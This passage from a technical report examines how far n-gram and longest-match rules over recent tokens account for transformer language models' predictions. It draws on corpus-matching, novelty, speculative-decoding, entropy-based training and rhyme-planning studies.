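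Real text has both patterns. Hard and easy predictions alternate to some extent because the start of a word is usually harder to predict than the rest. But text also has long easy stretches, such as the Latin name of the swallow, where the rule and the model agreed on eight pieces in a row. If they agreed on each piece independently with probability 68%, they would agree on all eight about 5% of the time.

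One measure of the clustering comes from Ranjan and Venkitesh's copying program, which repeats up to 15 tokens from earlier in the text. On general text, Qwen3-4B agreed with the first copied token 76% of the time. When it had agreed with the first 14, it agreed with the fifteenth 96% of the time. The data they used to fit their formula for this model contain 19,699 matches and 14,560 rejected tokens. A copy ends at its first rejected token, so about 26% of the copies apparently had no errors. If each token had an independent 76% chance of agreement, only 1.6% of 15-token copies would have had no errors.

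These runs are probably longer than those of a rule based on training data, because the program copies only after finding a match of at least five tokens, and text that has begun to repeat itself tends to keep repeating.

### A fixed rule on text that models wrote

*Infini-gram* tests its longest-match rule, which needs no hindsight, on generated text. The corpus was the training part of The Pile, with 360 billion tokens, from which the researchers first removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test texts. They counted a prediction as correct if the rule gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5, which slightly understates how often that token was the rule's first choice.

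On human-written text, the rule correctly predicted 47% of tokens, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model built from the same corpus. The median match was six tokens long. With matches of 15 tokens or more, the rule was right over 75% of the time.

At more than half of the tokens, the longest match had only one continuation in the corpus, and the rule predicted 75% of these tokens correctly. This implies that it was right for no more than about 19% of the others. Most of its correct predictions were therefore close to quotation, because the writer had continued the matched words with the only token that followed them in the corpus.

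The researchers gave models the first 50 tokens of each document and had them generate the rest. The models ranged from a 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo to a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. Greedy decoding produced longer matches with the corpus than human writing did. More randomness shortened the matches and lowered the agreement. Nucleus sampling came closest to human text in this respect. It draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability. Larger models had slightly longer matches and slightly higher agreement.

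Overall agreement was similar to that for human text, so the rule probably predicted roughly half of the tokens. Nguyen's backoff model was in the same range, agreeing with his transformers on 57% of tokens in the stories and 44% in Wikipedia.

Under greedy decoding, every token in the text is the model's top choice, so the test measures nearly the same thing as top-1 agreement. Sampling sometimes picks a lower-ranked token, and the rule is then marked wrong even if its top token matched the model's. So lower agreement on sampled text doesn't mean that the model's predictions have become less like the rule's.

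With greedy decoding, agreement did not rise steadily with the length of the match, which doesn't fit a model that simply follows the longest match. For the smallest Llama-2 model, agreement dropped sharply at matches of 19, 23, 27 and 31 tokens. The researchers suspect that the way the model represents token positions causes these drops, but they leave the question open.

Llama-2 dates from 2023, and nobody seems to have published the same measurement for a more recent model.

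Mixing the rule's distribution with that of the largest Llama-2 model lowered perplexity on The Pile's test set from 4.65 to 4.20. In preliminary experiments, though, the mixture didn't seem to help with writing open-ended text and could even harm it. The rule sometimes predicted a completely irrelevant token, and the text then went off topic. A rule can improve predictions on average but make generated text worse, because a single bad token stays in the context for everything that follows.

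### Familiar phrases in new sentences

Using the longest-match rule alone to generate text would soon lead to copying. Once the longest match occurs only once in the corpus, the rule adds the next token from that document. The match is then one token longer and still unique, so the rule keeps copying the document to its end.

A backoff model limited to seven tokens of context has a milder version of the same problem. Each token it generates has followed the matched context somewhere in the training data, so the match grows until it reaches seven tokens. From then on, every eight-token sequence it generates already occurs in the data, whether it uses greedy decoding or sampling.

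Transformers don't write like this. In *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers and an LSTM, an older type of network, on 103 million words of Wikipedia. They gave each model 1,000 prompts from new articles and had it write 1,000 words after each, sampling every word from the 40 it rated most probable. They then compared the results with the human-written continuations, counting an item as novel if it occurred neither in the training data nor earlier in the same text.

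| Share that was novel | Models | Human authors |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word sequences | 2–3% | 6% |
| Three-word sequences | 17–22% | 31% |
| Pairs of words in a given grammatical relation | 7–8% | 13% |
| Whole-sentence grammatical structures | 83–87% | 82% |

The models reused short sequences more than people did, but most of their sequences of five or more words were new. Nearly all sequences longer than six words were new, and at those lengths the models' text was more novel than the human text. Fewer than 5% of ten-word sequences were copies. The same pattern held for GPT-2, which was trained on a much larger set of 7.7 billion words.

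A generated sentence can easily be new even when all its short pieces come from the training data. The three-sentence corpus from the start of this report contains "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". A bigram model trained on it can write "Sam I do not like green eggs and ham". Every pair of adjacent words in this sentence occurs in the corpus, but the sentence doesn't, and neither does "Sam I do". Each added word is another chance to switch from one training sentence to another, so longer sequences are less likely to have occurred before.

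This also explains how a longest-match rule can predict about half of a model's tokens even though the model copies so little. A long copy requires the model's tokens to agree with the rule's predictions many times in a row. When a token differs from the prediction, it usually breaks the current match, and the next prediction is based on a shorter one.

The novelty figures are evidence against the backoff model as an account of how transformers write, but not against Nguyen's larger rulesets, because a rule with a wildcard can produce a new sequence. For example, after "the tired dog", the pattern "the * dog" may lead to "barked" even if "the tired dog barked" never occurs in the training data.

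The reuse of short sequences also depends on how the program picks tokens. When McCoy and colleagues sampled from the models' full distributions, more of the short sequences were novel than in human text, but the quality of the text was worse. So the extra reuse in the table comes partly from excluding unlikely tokens. Model size had no clear effect on novelty across four versions of GPT-2.

Models sometimes copy long passages from their training data. GPT-2 reproduced several of more than 1,000 words. The 100-word sequences that the models copied appeared in the training data more than ten times on average, whereas a typical sequence of that length appears once. The models trained on Wikipedia copied some of these sequences from 159 formulaic articles about an annual boat race.

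More recent measurements also find that long copies are rare under ordinary conditions. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested open models, including OLMo 3. With general prompts, 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs contained a run of 50 or more tokens that occurs word for word in the training data. The share was 1.4% to 2.8% for prompts on specific subjects, some of which led into standard phrases such as a licence notice, and 9.0% to 13.6% when the prompt was the beginning of a training document. *Mimir* (2026), which introduces a model with under 2 billion parameters, reports an audit that used 1,000 ordinary prompts in English and Danish. Two of the English comparisons each found one match of that length, and the others found none.

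Short matches are weak evidence of copying. In the tests with OLMo 3, even the prompts, which were not in the training data, contained matching runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens on average. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* also cites a test of OLMo 2 32B on ten-token continuations. The model reproduced continuations of texts outside its training data about 24% as often as continuations of texts inside it. It can't have copied text it wasn't trained on, so good prediction alone sometimes produces ten matching tokens. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that marks the longest stretches of a model's answer that occur in its training data. Finding a phrase there is not enough to show that the model produced it by looking up counts.

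A new sequence of words can also repeat old information, as a paraphrase does, so *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compares meanings with the corpus instead of n-grams. Random words form many new n-grams too, even when they make no sense. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) therefore combines the share of new n-grams, a, with a quality score, b, using the harmonic mean 2ab/(a + b). A text with 0.9 for originality and 0.1 for quality scores only 0.18. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) counts an expression as creative only if human judges find that it makes sense and fits its context as well as being new.

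These refinements matter less than the plain counts for the claim about rules. A high share of new long sequences shows that the model isn't simply copying, but a paraphrase or nonsense could come from either a rule or something more sophisticated.

### N-gram guesses during generation

Speculative decoding with an n-gram table as the fast model offers a more direct test. The table predicts the next few tokens, and the large model keeps only those before the first one it rejects. Because the table makes its predictions before the large model's output is known, they can't be picked in hindsight.

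van den Bosch (2026), in *Towards Green Text Generation*, used tables that predict a token from the four before it. If the four tokens never occur together in the table's training text, the program ignores the least informative positions until it finds a match, then guesses the most common next token. In Nguyen's notation, it replaces those positions with wildcards in an order that it fixed in advance. The large model was Mistral-7B with greedy decoding. It wrote 100 tokens after each of 100 prompts for each kind of text. The table below shows the percentage of guesses it accepted when the drafts were three tokens long.

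| Text | N-gram table from the same kind of text | N-gram table from educational web pages | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 14.8% | 12.2% | 25.2% |
| Medical articles | 18.2% | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| EU legislation | 38.1% | 18.8% | 21.1% |

These percentages are lower than the per-token agreement rate because every guess after the first mistake counts as rejected. If the chance of agreement were the same value p at each position, the average number of accepted tokens in a three-token draft would be p + p² + p³. The averages in the first column were 0.44, 0.54 and 1.13 tokens, which give p of about 31%, 36% and 59%. The first two are well below the 47% that the longest-match rule reached on human text, but the tables here used far less text and at most four tokens of context. Mistral's developers also haven't released its training data, so none of the tables could use counts from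 it.

A low acceptance rate could mean either that n-gram rules describe the model poorly or that its output is hard for any other predictor to guess. Comparing the n-gram tables with TinyLlama, a transformer with 1.1 billion parameters, helps distinguish these explanations. On Wikipedia and medical text, TinyLlama did better than the tables, so some of Mistral's output was predictable in ways the tables missed. On legislation, the matching table did much better than TinyLlama. However, TinyLlama is only one small chat model, and another network might do better.

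The tables work well on legislation because so much of it is standard wording. In the texts that Mistral wrote, 73.6% of the distinct four-token sequences in a legal text also occurred in another legal text, compared with 14.9% for medical articles and 26.7% for Wikipedia. Repetition within a text can't explain the difference, because the legal texts repeated themselves the least. The source of the counts mattered more than their number. The web table came from nearly twelve times as much text as the legal table, but its acceptance rate on legislation was only half as high. The rate for a table from medical articles was only 7.5%.

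Agreement also clusters somewhat in the longer drafts. If each legal guess had a 59% chance of acceptance regardless of the others, drafts of eight tokens would average 1.40 accepted tokens, but they actually averaged 1.53. This comparison is rough, since drafts of different lengths start at different points in the text, but the difference is much smaller than for the copying program of Ranjan and Venkitesh.

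Even four tokens of context can be too many when an n-gram table is built from little text. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* tested n-gram tables in 13 languages, most with between 46,000 and 25 million tokens of training text. Bigram tables had the highest acceptance rates in every language.

Tables built from the prompt and the model's own output behave differently, because they grow as the model writes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, let a program using such a table copy up to 20 tokens at a time. The accepted copies were short for most requests, but longer than 15 tokens for a few. The program worked best on code editing, because much of the original code reappears in the answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, copying gave a greater speed-up than networks trained to draft text once the overlap between prompt and answer passed 0.6 on a standard scale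 from 0 to 1.

Copying also became easier as answers grew longer. Liu and colleagues gave difficult science questions to Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, where it works through a problem before answering. In outputs under 4,000 tokens, the average number of tokens gained at each step rose from about 1.6 to 3.7 as the text went on. In outputs over 13,000 tokens, it ranged from 2.7 to 5. These figures include one token that the model supplies at each step. The reasoning repeats variables, equations and phrases, which gives the program more to copy. Near the end, the average fell, probably because the model had stopped reasoning and started writing its final answer.

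## Predictions that rules over recent tokens do not give

For each of his model's predictions, Nguyen picked the closest match from 610 rules after seeing the prediction. The chosen rule's top token still differed from the model's for about a fifth of the tokens in the stories and a third in Wikipedia. Top-1 agreement gives every token the same weight, so it doesn't show whether these mismatches are trivial or include most of the text's content.

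Some differences between the model's top token and the rule's are trivial. In a story about Roxy, the model predicted "unusual" after "found an" and the rule predicted "old", but either word fits. The difference after "One day, R" is more serious, because the model's "oxy" continues the story about Roxy, while the rule's "over" introduces a dog named Rover.

A rule can agree with a model on most tokens and still fail at the one that requires arithmetic. Take the invented text "Mia had 17 shells. She found 25 more on the beach, so now she has 42 shells." The second sentence has 15 tokens if every word, number and punctuation mark is one token. If the rule and the model agree on all of them except "42", the only token that requires the sum, agreement is 93%.

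At that point, a seven-token rule covers only "the beach, so now she has", while the 25 is ten tokens back and the 17 is fifteen. A longer template would hardly help, because it would need counts for passages where these two numbers occur at these exact distances. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and counts for 17 and 25 don't help with 18 and 25. With hundreds of rules to choose from, one might still match by luck.

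### Uncertain tokens in reasoning

Research on training models to reason offers one way to look for the tokens that matter most. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, ranked tokens by entropy, which measures how uncertain a next-token distribution is:

H = −Σ p(t) · log p(t), summed over every token t in the vocabulary.

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability. It is 0.67 nats for a 60/40 choice between two tokens, and 1.21 nats for the four candidates after "So long and thanks for" in the textbook example.

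Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, work through competition mathematics problems and calculated the entropy of its predictions at more than a million tokens. About half were below 0.01 nats. In a choice between two tokens, an entropy of 0.01 nats means that one has roughly 99.9% of the probability. A fifth were above 0.672 nats. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "however", "since" and "suppose", and those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens, because the reasoning can go in different directions from there.

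To find out whether these tokens matter for training, they used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model writes several solutions to the same problem and a program checks the final answers. Each solution then gets a score,

A = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight solutions are correct, A is 1.73 for those two and −0.58 for the other six. Ordinary training makes every token of a solution more probable if A is positive and less probable if it is negative. Wang and colleagues applied this update only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

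| Starting model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% | Average of six tests, all tokens | Average of six tests, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 | 66.6 | 70.7 |

The benefit grows with model size and is close to zero for the smallest model. The largest gain, 11 percentage points, amounts to about three problems on the AIME, an American contest for high-school students with 30 problems a year. Training the 8B model on only the other 80% of tokens left it performing much worse than ordinary training did.

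*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the changes from training are similarly concentrated. In a sample of 2,048 tokens of mathematical text, the higher-entropy half accounted for 99.8% of the change in the model's predictions, and the top tenth for 70.3%. The softmax function partly explains this. When a token's score rises slightly, its probability p changes in proportion to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.001 at p = 0.999, so the same small rise in score changes the probability about 250 times as much in the first case.

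Later results cast doubt on how special the uncertain (high-entropy) tokens are. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the 8B model on a random 20% of tokens and reached a score of 42.60, against 43.55 with all tokens. In a second set of runs on different data, the score was 34.35 with only the uncertain tokens, 34.39 with all tokens and 33.70 with a random fifth. These differences are no larger than the usual variation between runs. On the AIME problems alone, training on the uncertain tokens did worse than training on all tokens (1.84 against 5.83). The evidence that a minority of tokens can beat the full set therefore comes from the 14B and 32B models, which this comparison did not cover. A random fifth also contains uncertain tokens in their usual proportion, so the good results from training on it don't conflict with the poor results from training only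 on the certain tokens.

High entropy is only a rough guide to a token's importance. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that most tokens used to plan the next step of a solution have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are used this way. Some affect only phrasing, such as the choice between "company" and "company's" (*Reasoning Pattern Matters*, 2025). *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that the top 1% of tokens by entropy are mainly items like "sqrt", "times" and line breaks, while words such as "But" and "Wait" appear among the low-probability tokens that the model picked.

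*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that entropy measures the spread of the whole distribution, so it can be high even when one token is far more likely than any other. If one token has a probability of 0.7 and 300 others have 0.001 each, the entropy is 2.3 nats, more than three times that of an even choice between two tokens. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* uses a more direct test, which replaces the token with another candidate, lets the model finish the text several times and checks whether the outcome changes.

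None of these experiments involved n-gram rules, and nobody seems to have published Nguyen's agreement figures separately for certain and uncertain tokens. If half the tokens in his stories were nearly certain and the rules matched all of those, agreement on the other half would be 56%. But a model can also be certain of predictions that the rules do not give. A model that can add gives "42" nearly all the probability, so a ranking by entropy would place it among the routine tokens. The same is probably true of "oxy".

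One could find the tokens that depend on distant text by running the model twice at each position, once with the full context and once with only the last seven tokens, and measuring the variational distance between the two predictions. Nguyen ran a model on similarly shortened contexts to study overfitting. Where the distance is large, a rule that uses only those seven tokens could match the full-context prediction only by chance.

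A correct solution to an unfamiliar AIME problem is evidence that a language model does more than look up what usually follows the last few tokens. Rules based on recent tokens could still agree with the model at a high average rate, since they could match every routine token in the solution and miss only the few that make it correct.

### Languages that exist only in the prompt

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* asks models to write unusual text, for which familiar word sequences are of little use. The title refers to the view that language models only stitch words together according to how often they co-occur. The researchers described invented languages to GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3, testing Qwen3 with and without its reasoning mode. Each model produced 50 outputs per task.

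The hardest task was to translate "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." into a language of digits and punctuation marks. The first sentence works like this:

| English | Translation | How it is built |
|---|---|---|
| Her | 354 | pronoun (3), female (5), possessive (4) |
| mother's | 756 | male parent (7), made female (5), possessive (6) |
| cat | 8 | cat (8) |
| was happy | 95! | "to be" (9), past (5), positive feeling (!) |

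With 0 for each space and a dash at the end, the sentence becomes 354075608095!-. The prompt writes the digits as words, so the model can't copy the answer's symbols from it.

The researchers searched eight training corpora, the largest with 4.6 trillion tokens, for phrases from their prompts and answers. They found only a paraphrase of the instruction that 0 is the space symbol, which occurred at most four times in any corpus. The examples they looked at came from an embroidery manual and a forum question about email links.

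The Infini-gram check mentioned earlier covered 12 versions of the digit task and another translation task. Some versions already included most of the answer. In one version, the most probable next token in one corpus appeared somewhere in the rest of the answer. No version produced a token that matched the first three characters of the correct continuation.

The remaining tasks have many valid answers, so the researchers used a cruder measure, how many tokens 13 tokenizers need to encode a sample answer. Per character, the digit language took 2.9 times as many tokens as a plain English story. A version of English with an extra verb in every clause took only 1.1 times as many, so its surface form is much closer to ordinary text.

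The score on the digit task measures how closely short character sequences in each output match the correct answer, with 1 being a perfect match. The median score was 0.65 for Qwen3 in reasoning mode, 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen3 sometimes got the whole answer right.

In the other translation task, every model came closer to the correct answer than random strings did. Even a program that repeated the sentence to be translated would probably do better than random strings, because the correct answer reuses the name and the verb stems from that sentence.

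A story-writing task has a better control. Two prompts gave the same list of rare letter pairs, such as "qx" and "zj", but one asked for a story in a language built from them and the other asked for a story in English. In GPT-4o's outputs, these pairs made up a median of 57% of all letter pairs with the first prompt and 0.2% with the second. The wording of the prompts differed slightly, but a rule that just copies letter pairs from the prompt would have produced many of them both times. Llama, the only model tested that was not trained to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference between the two prompts.

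In the extra-verb language, one verb in each pair had to be irrelevant and end in "-qw". When the prompt also required this verb to be unrelated in meaning to the other, the verbs in each pair became less similar in every model.

The researchers conclude that the models form abstractions based on what the instructions mean. Memorization is an unlikely alternative explanation, but the corpus search doesn't rule it out for Qwen3, the best model, because its training data are not public. OLMo's training data are public, but OLMo scored 0 on the digit task.

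A more likely alternative is that the models learned a general procedure for applying a key by training on ciphers and grammar exercises, and used it here symbol by symbol. This procedure still isn't an n-gram rule from the training data, since the key is new. The researchers see no sharp line between patterns and abstractions.

Qwen3's reasoning mode further complicates the comparison because the model could write up to 4,096 tokens, enough to translate each word separately before assembling the answer. A rule that copies from earlier text might then match much of the final line, because the model has just written its parts. The rule would miss each part's first appearance, where the translation happens.

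The results are good evidence that fixed counts from training data can't produce some of what these models write, but much weaker evidence about what the models do instead. The sharp drop on the digit task suggests that familiar forms still matter a good deal, although that task also had slightly more rules to combine.

### A rhyme prepared before the line

In 2025 Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that representations of words that rhyme with "grab it", including "rabbit", were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

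The researchers then changed the model's internal state at the line break. When they removed the part that represents "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they put in "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. That state therefore influenced how the line ended.

A rule that uses only the previous seven tokens can't use the rhyme. If every word is one token, the seven tokens before "rabbit" are the line break and "His hunger was like a starving". The comma, "it" and "grab" are eight, nine and ten tokens back. A longer rule would include them, but it could make a prediction only if the training text contained nearly the same couplet.

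The rule also gives probabilities for the next token only, so it can't favour a word because of what might come later in the line. A longer context wouldn't remove this limitation. Suppose that a rule based on "like a" had "starving" as its top token. Nguyen's method would record a match even if the model had favoured "starving" because it leads to "rabbit".

The evidence for this kind of planning is detailed but narrow. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to stand in for parts of the network and has features that are easier to interpret. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that people need hours to work out the circuits for even a short prompt.

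Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, call the Claude study qualitative and propose simpler tests that work on many models. They find that adding a vector to a model's internal state can change the rhyme it produces or, in a second task, its answer to a question. The effect is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Claude. However, rhyme is a favourable case, because the form of the poem fixes where the rhyming word will come. These experiments don't show how often a model prepares a later word in ordinary prose.

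### Rules over categories of words

The rhyming poem about mathematics, Nguyen's example of a task beyond n-gram rules, poses the same difficulty as the couplet because most rhyming words would be more than seven tokens apart. He calls it "intuitively clear" that the best current models go beyond such rules, but he ran no experiment to test this. His view is at least consistent with the finding that the regression on word frequency, 5-grams and meaning fits larger models less well.

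The higher-order rules that he suggests instead would use distributional categories, which are groups of words that occur in similar contexts, like the word classes of Brown and colleagues. A class-based rule splits the prediction into two steps:

P(t | context) = P(class of t | classes of the words in the context) × P(t | class of t)

For Mia's shells, the first step might give numbers a probability of 0.9 after "now she has". The second step divides that probability among the numbers using only how common each one is. If "two" makes up 20% of the numbers in the training stories and "42" makes up 0.1%, the rule gives "two" a probability of 0.18 and "42" a probability of 0.0009. These probabilities stay the same however many shells Mia found, so the rule can predict that a number comes next but not which number is correct.

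An extension of this sort could fail a test only if someone fixes the categories before seeing the model's predictions. Categories made up afterwards would fit any predictions, as would Nguyen's extreme ruleset with one rule for every token.

Rules that sort numbers into fixed classes can fail on addition. If a rule puts 17 and 18 in the same class, replacing one with the other should leave the prediction unchanged, but a model that adds will change its answer from 42 to 43. Giving every number its own class would repair the rule but bring back the 8,100 pairs. Adding an instruction to work out the sum would also repair it, but the prediction would no longer come from counts.

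A more promising rule for rhyme is to end the second line with a word that rhymes with the end of the first. A program with a rhyming dictionary could apply this rule, and its candidates would include "rabbit" and "habit", which is far better than any seven-token rule can do. But the rule applies only to the last word, so it implies that the rhyme has no effect on the rest of the line. Anthropic's experiment is evidence against this, because removing "rabbit" at the line break produced a new line, not just a new last word. A rule that also favoured words leading towards the rhyme would have to look ahead, which counts of past text can't do by themselves.

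A broader test would take the categories from the training data alone, fix how a rule is chosen, and measure agreement on new text. If the closest rule were still chosen in hindsight, it would also need a comparison with random categories, because a symbol for word classes would add thousands of rules to choose from.
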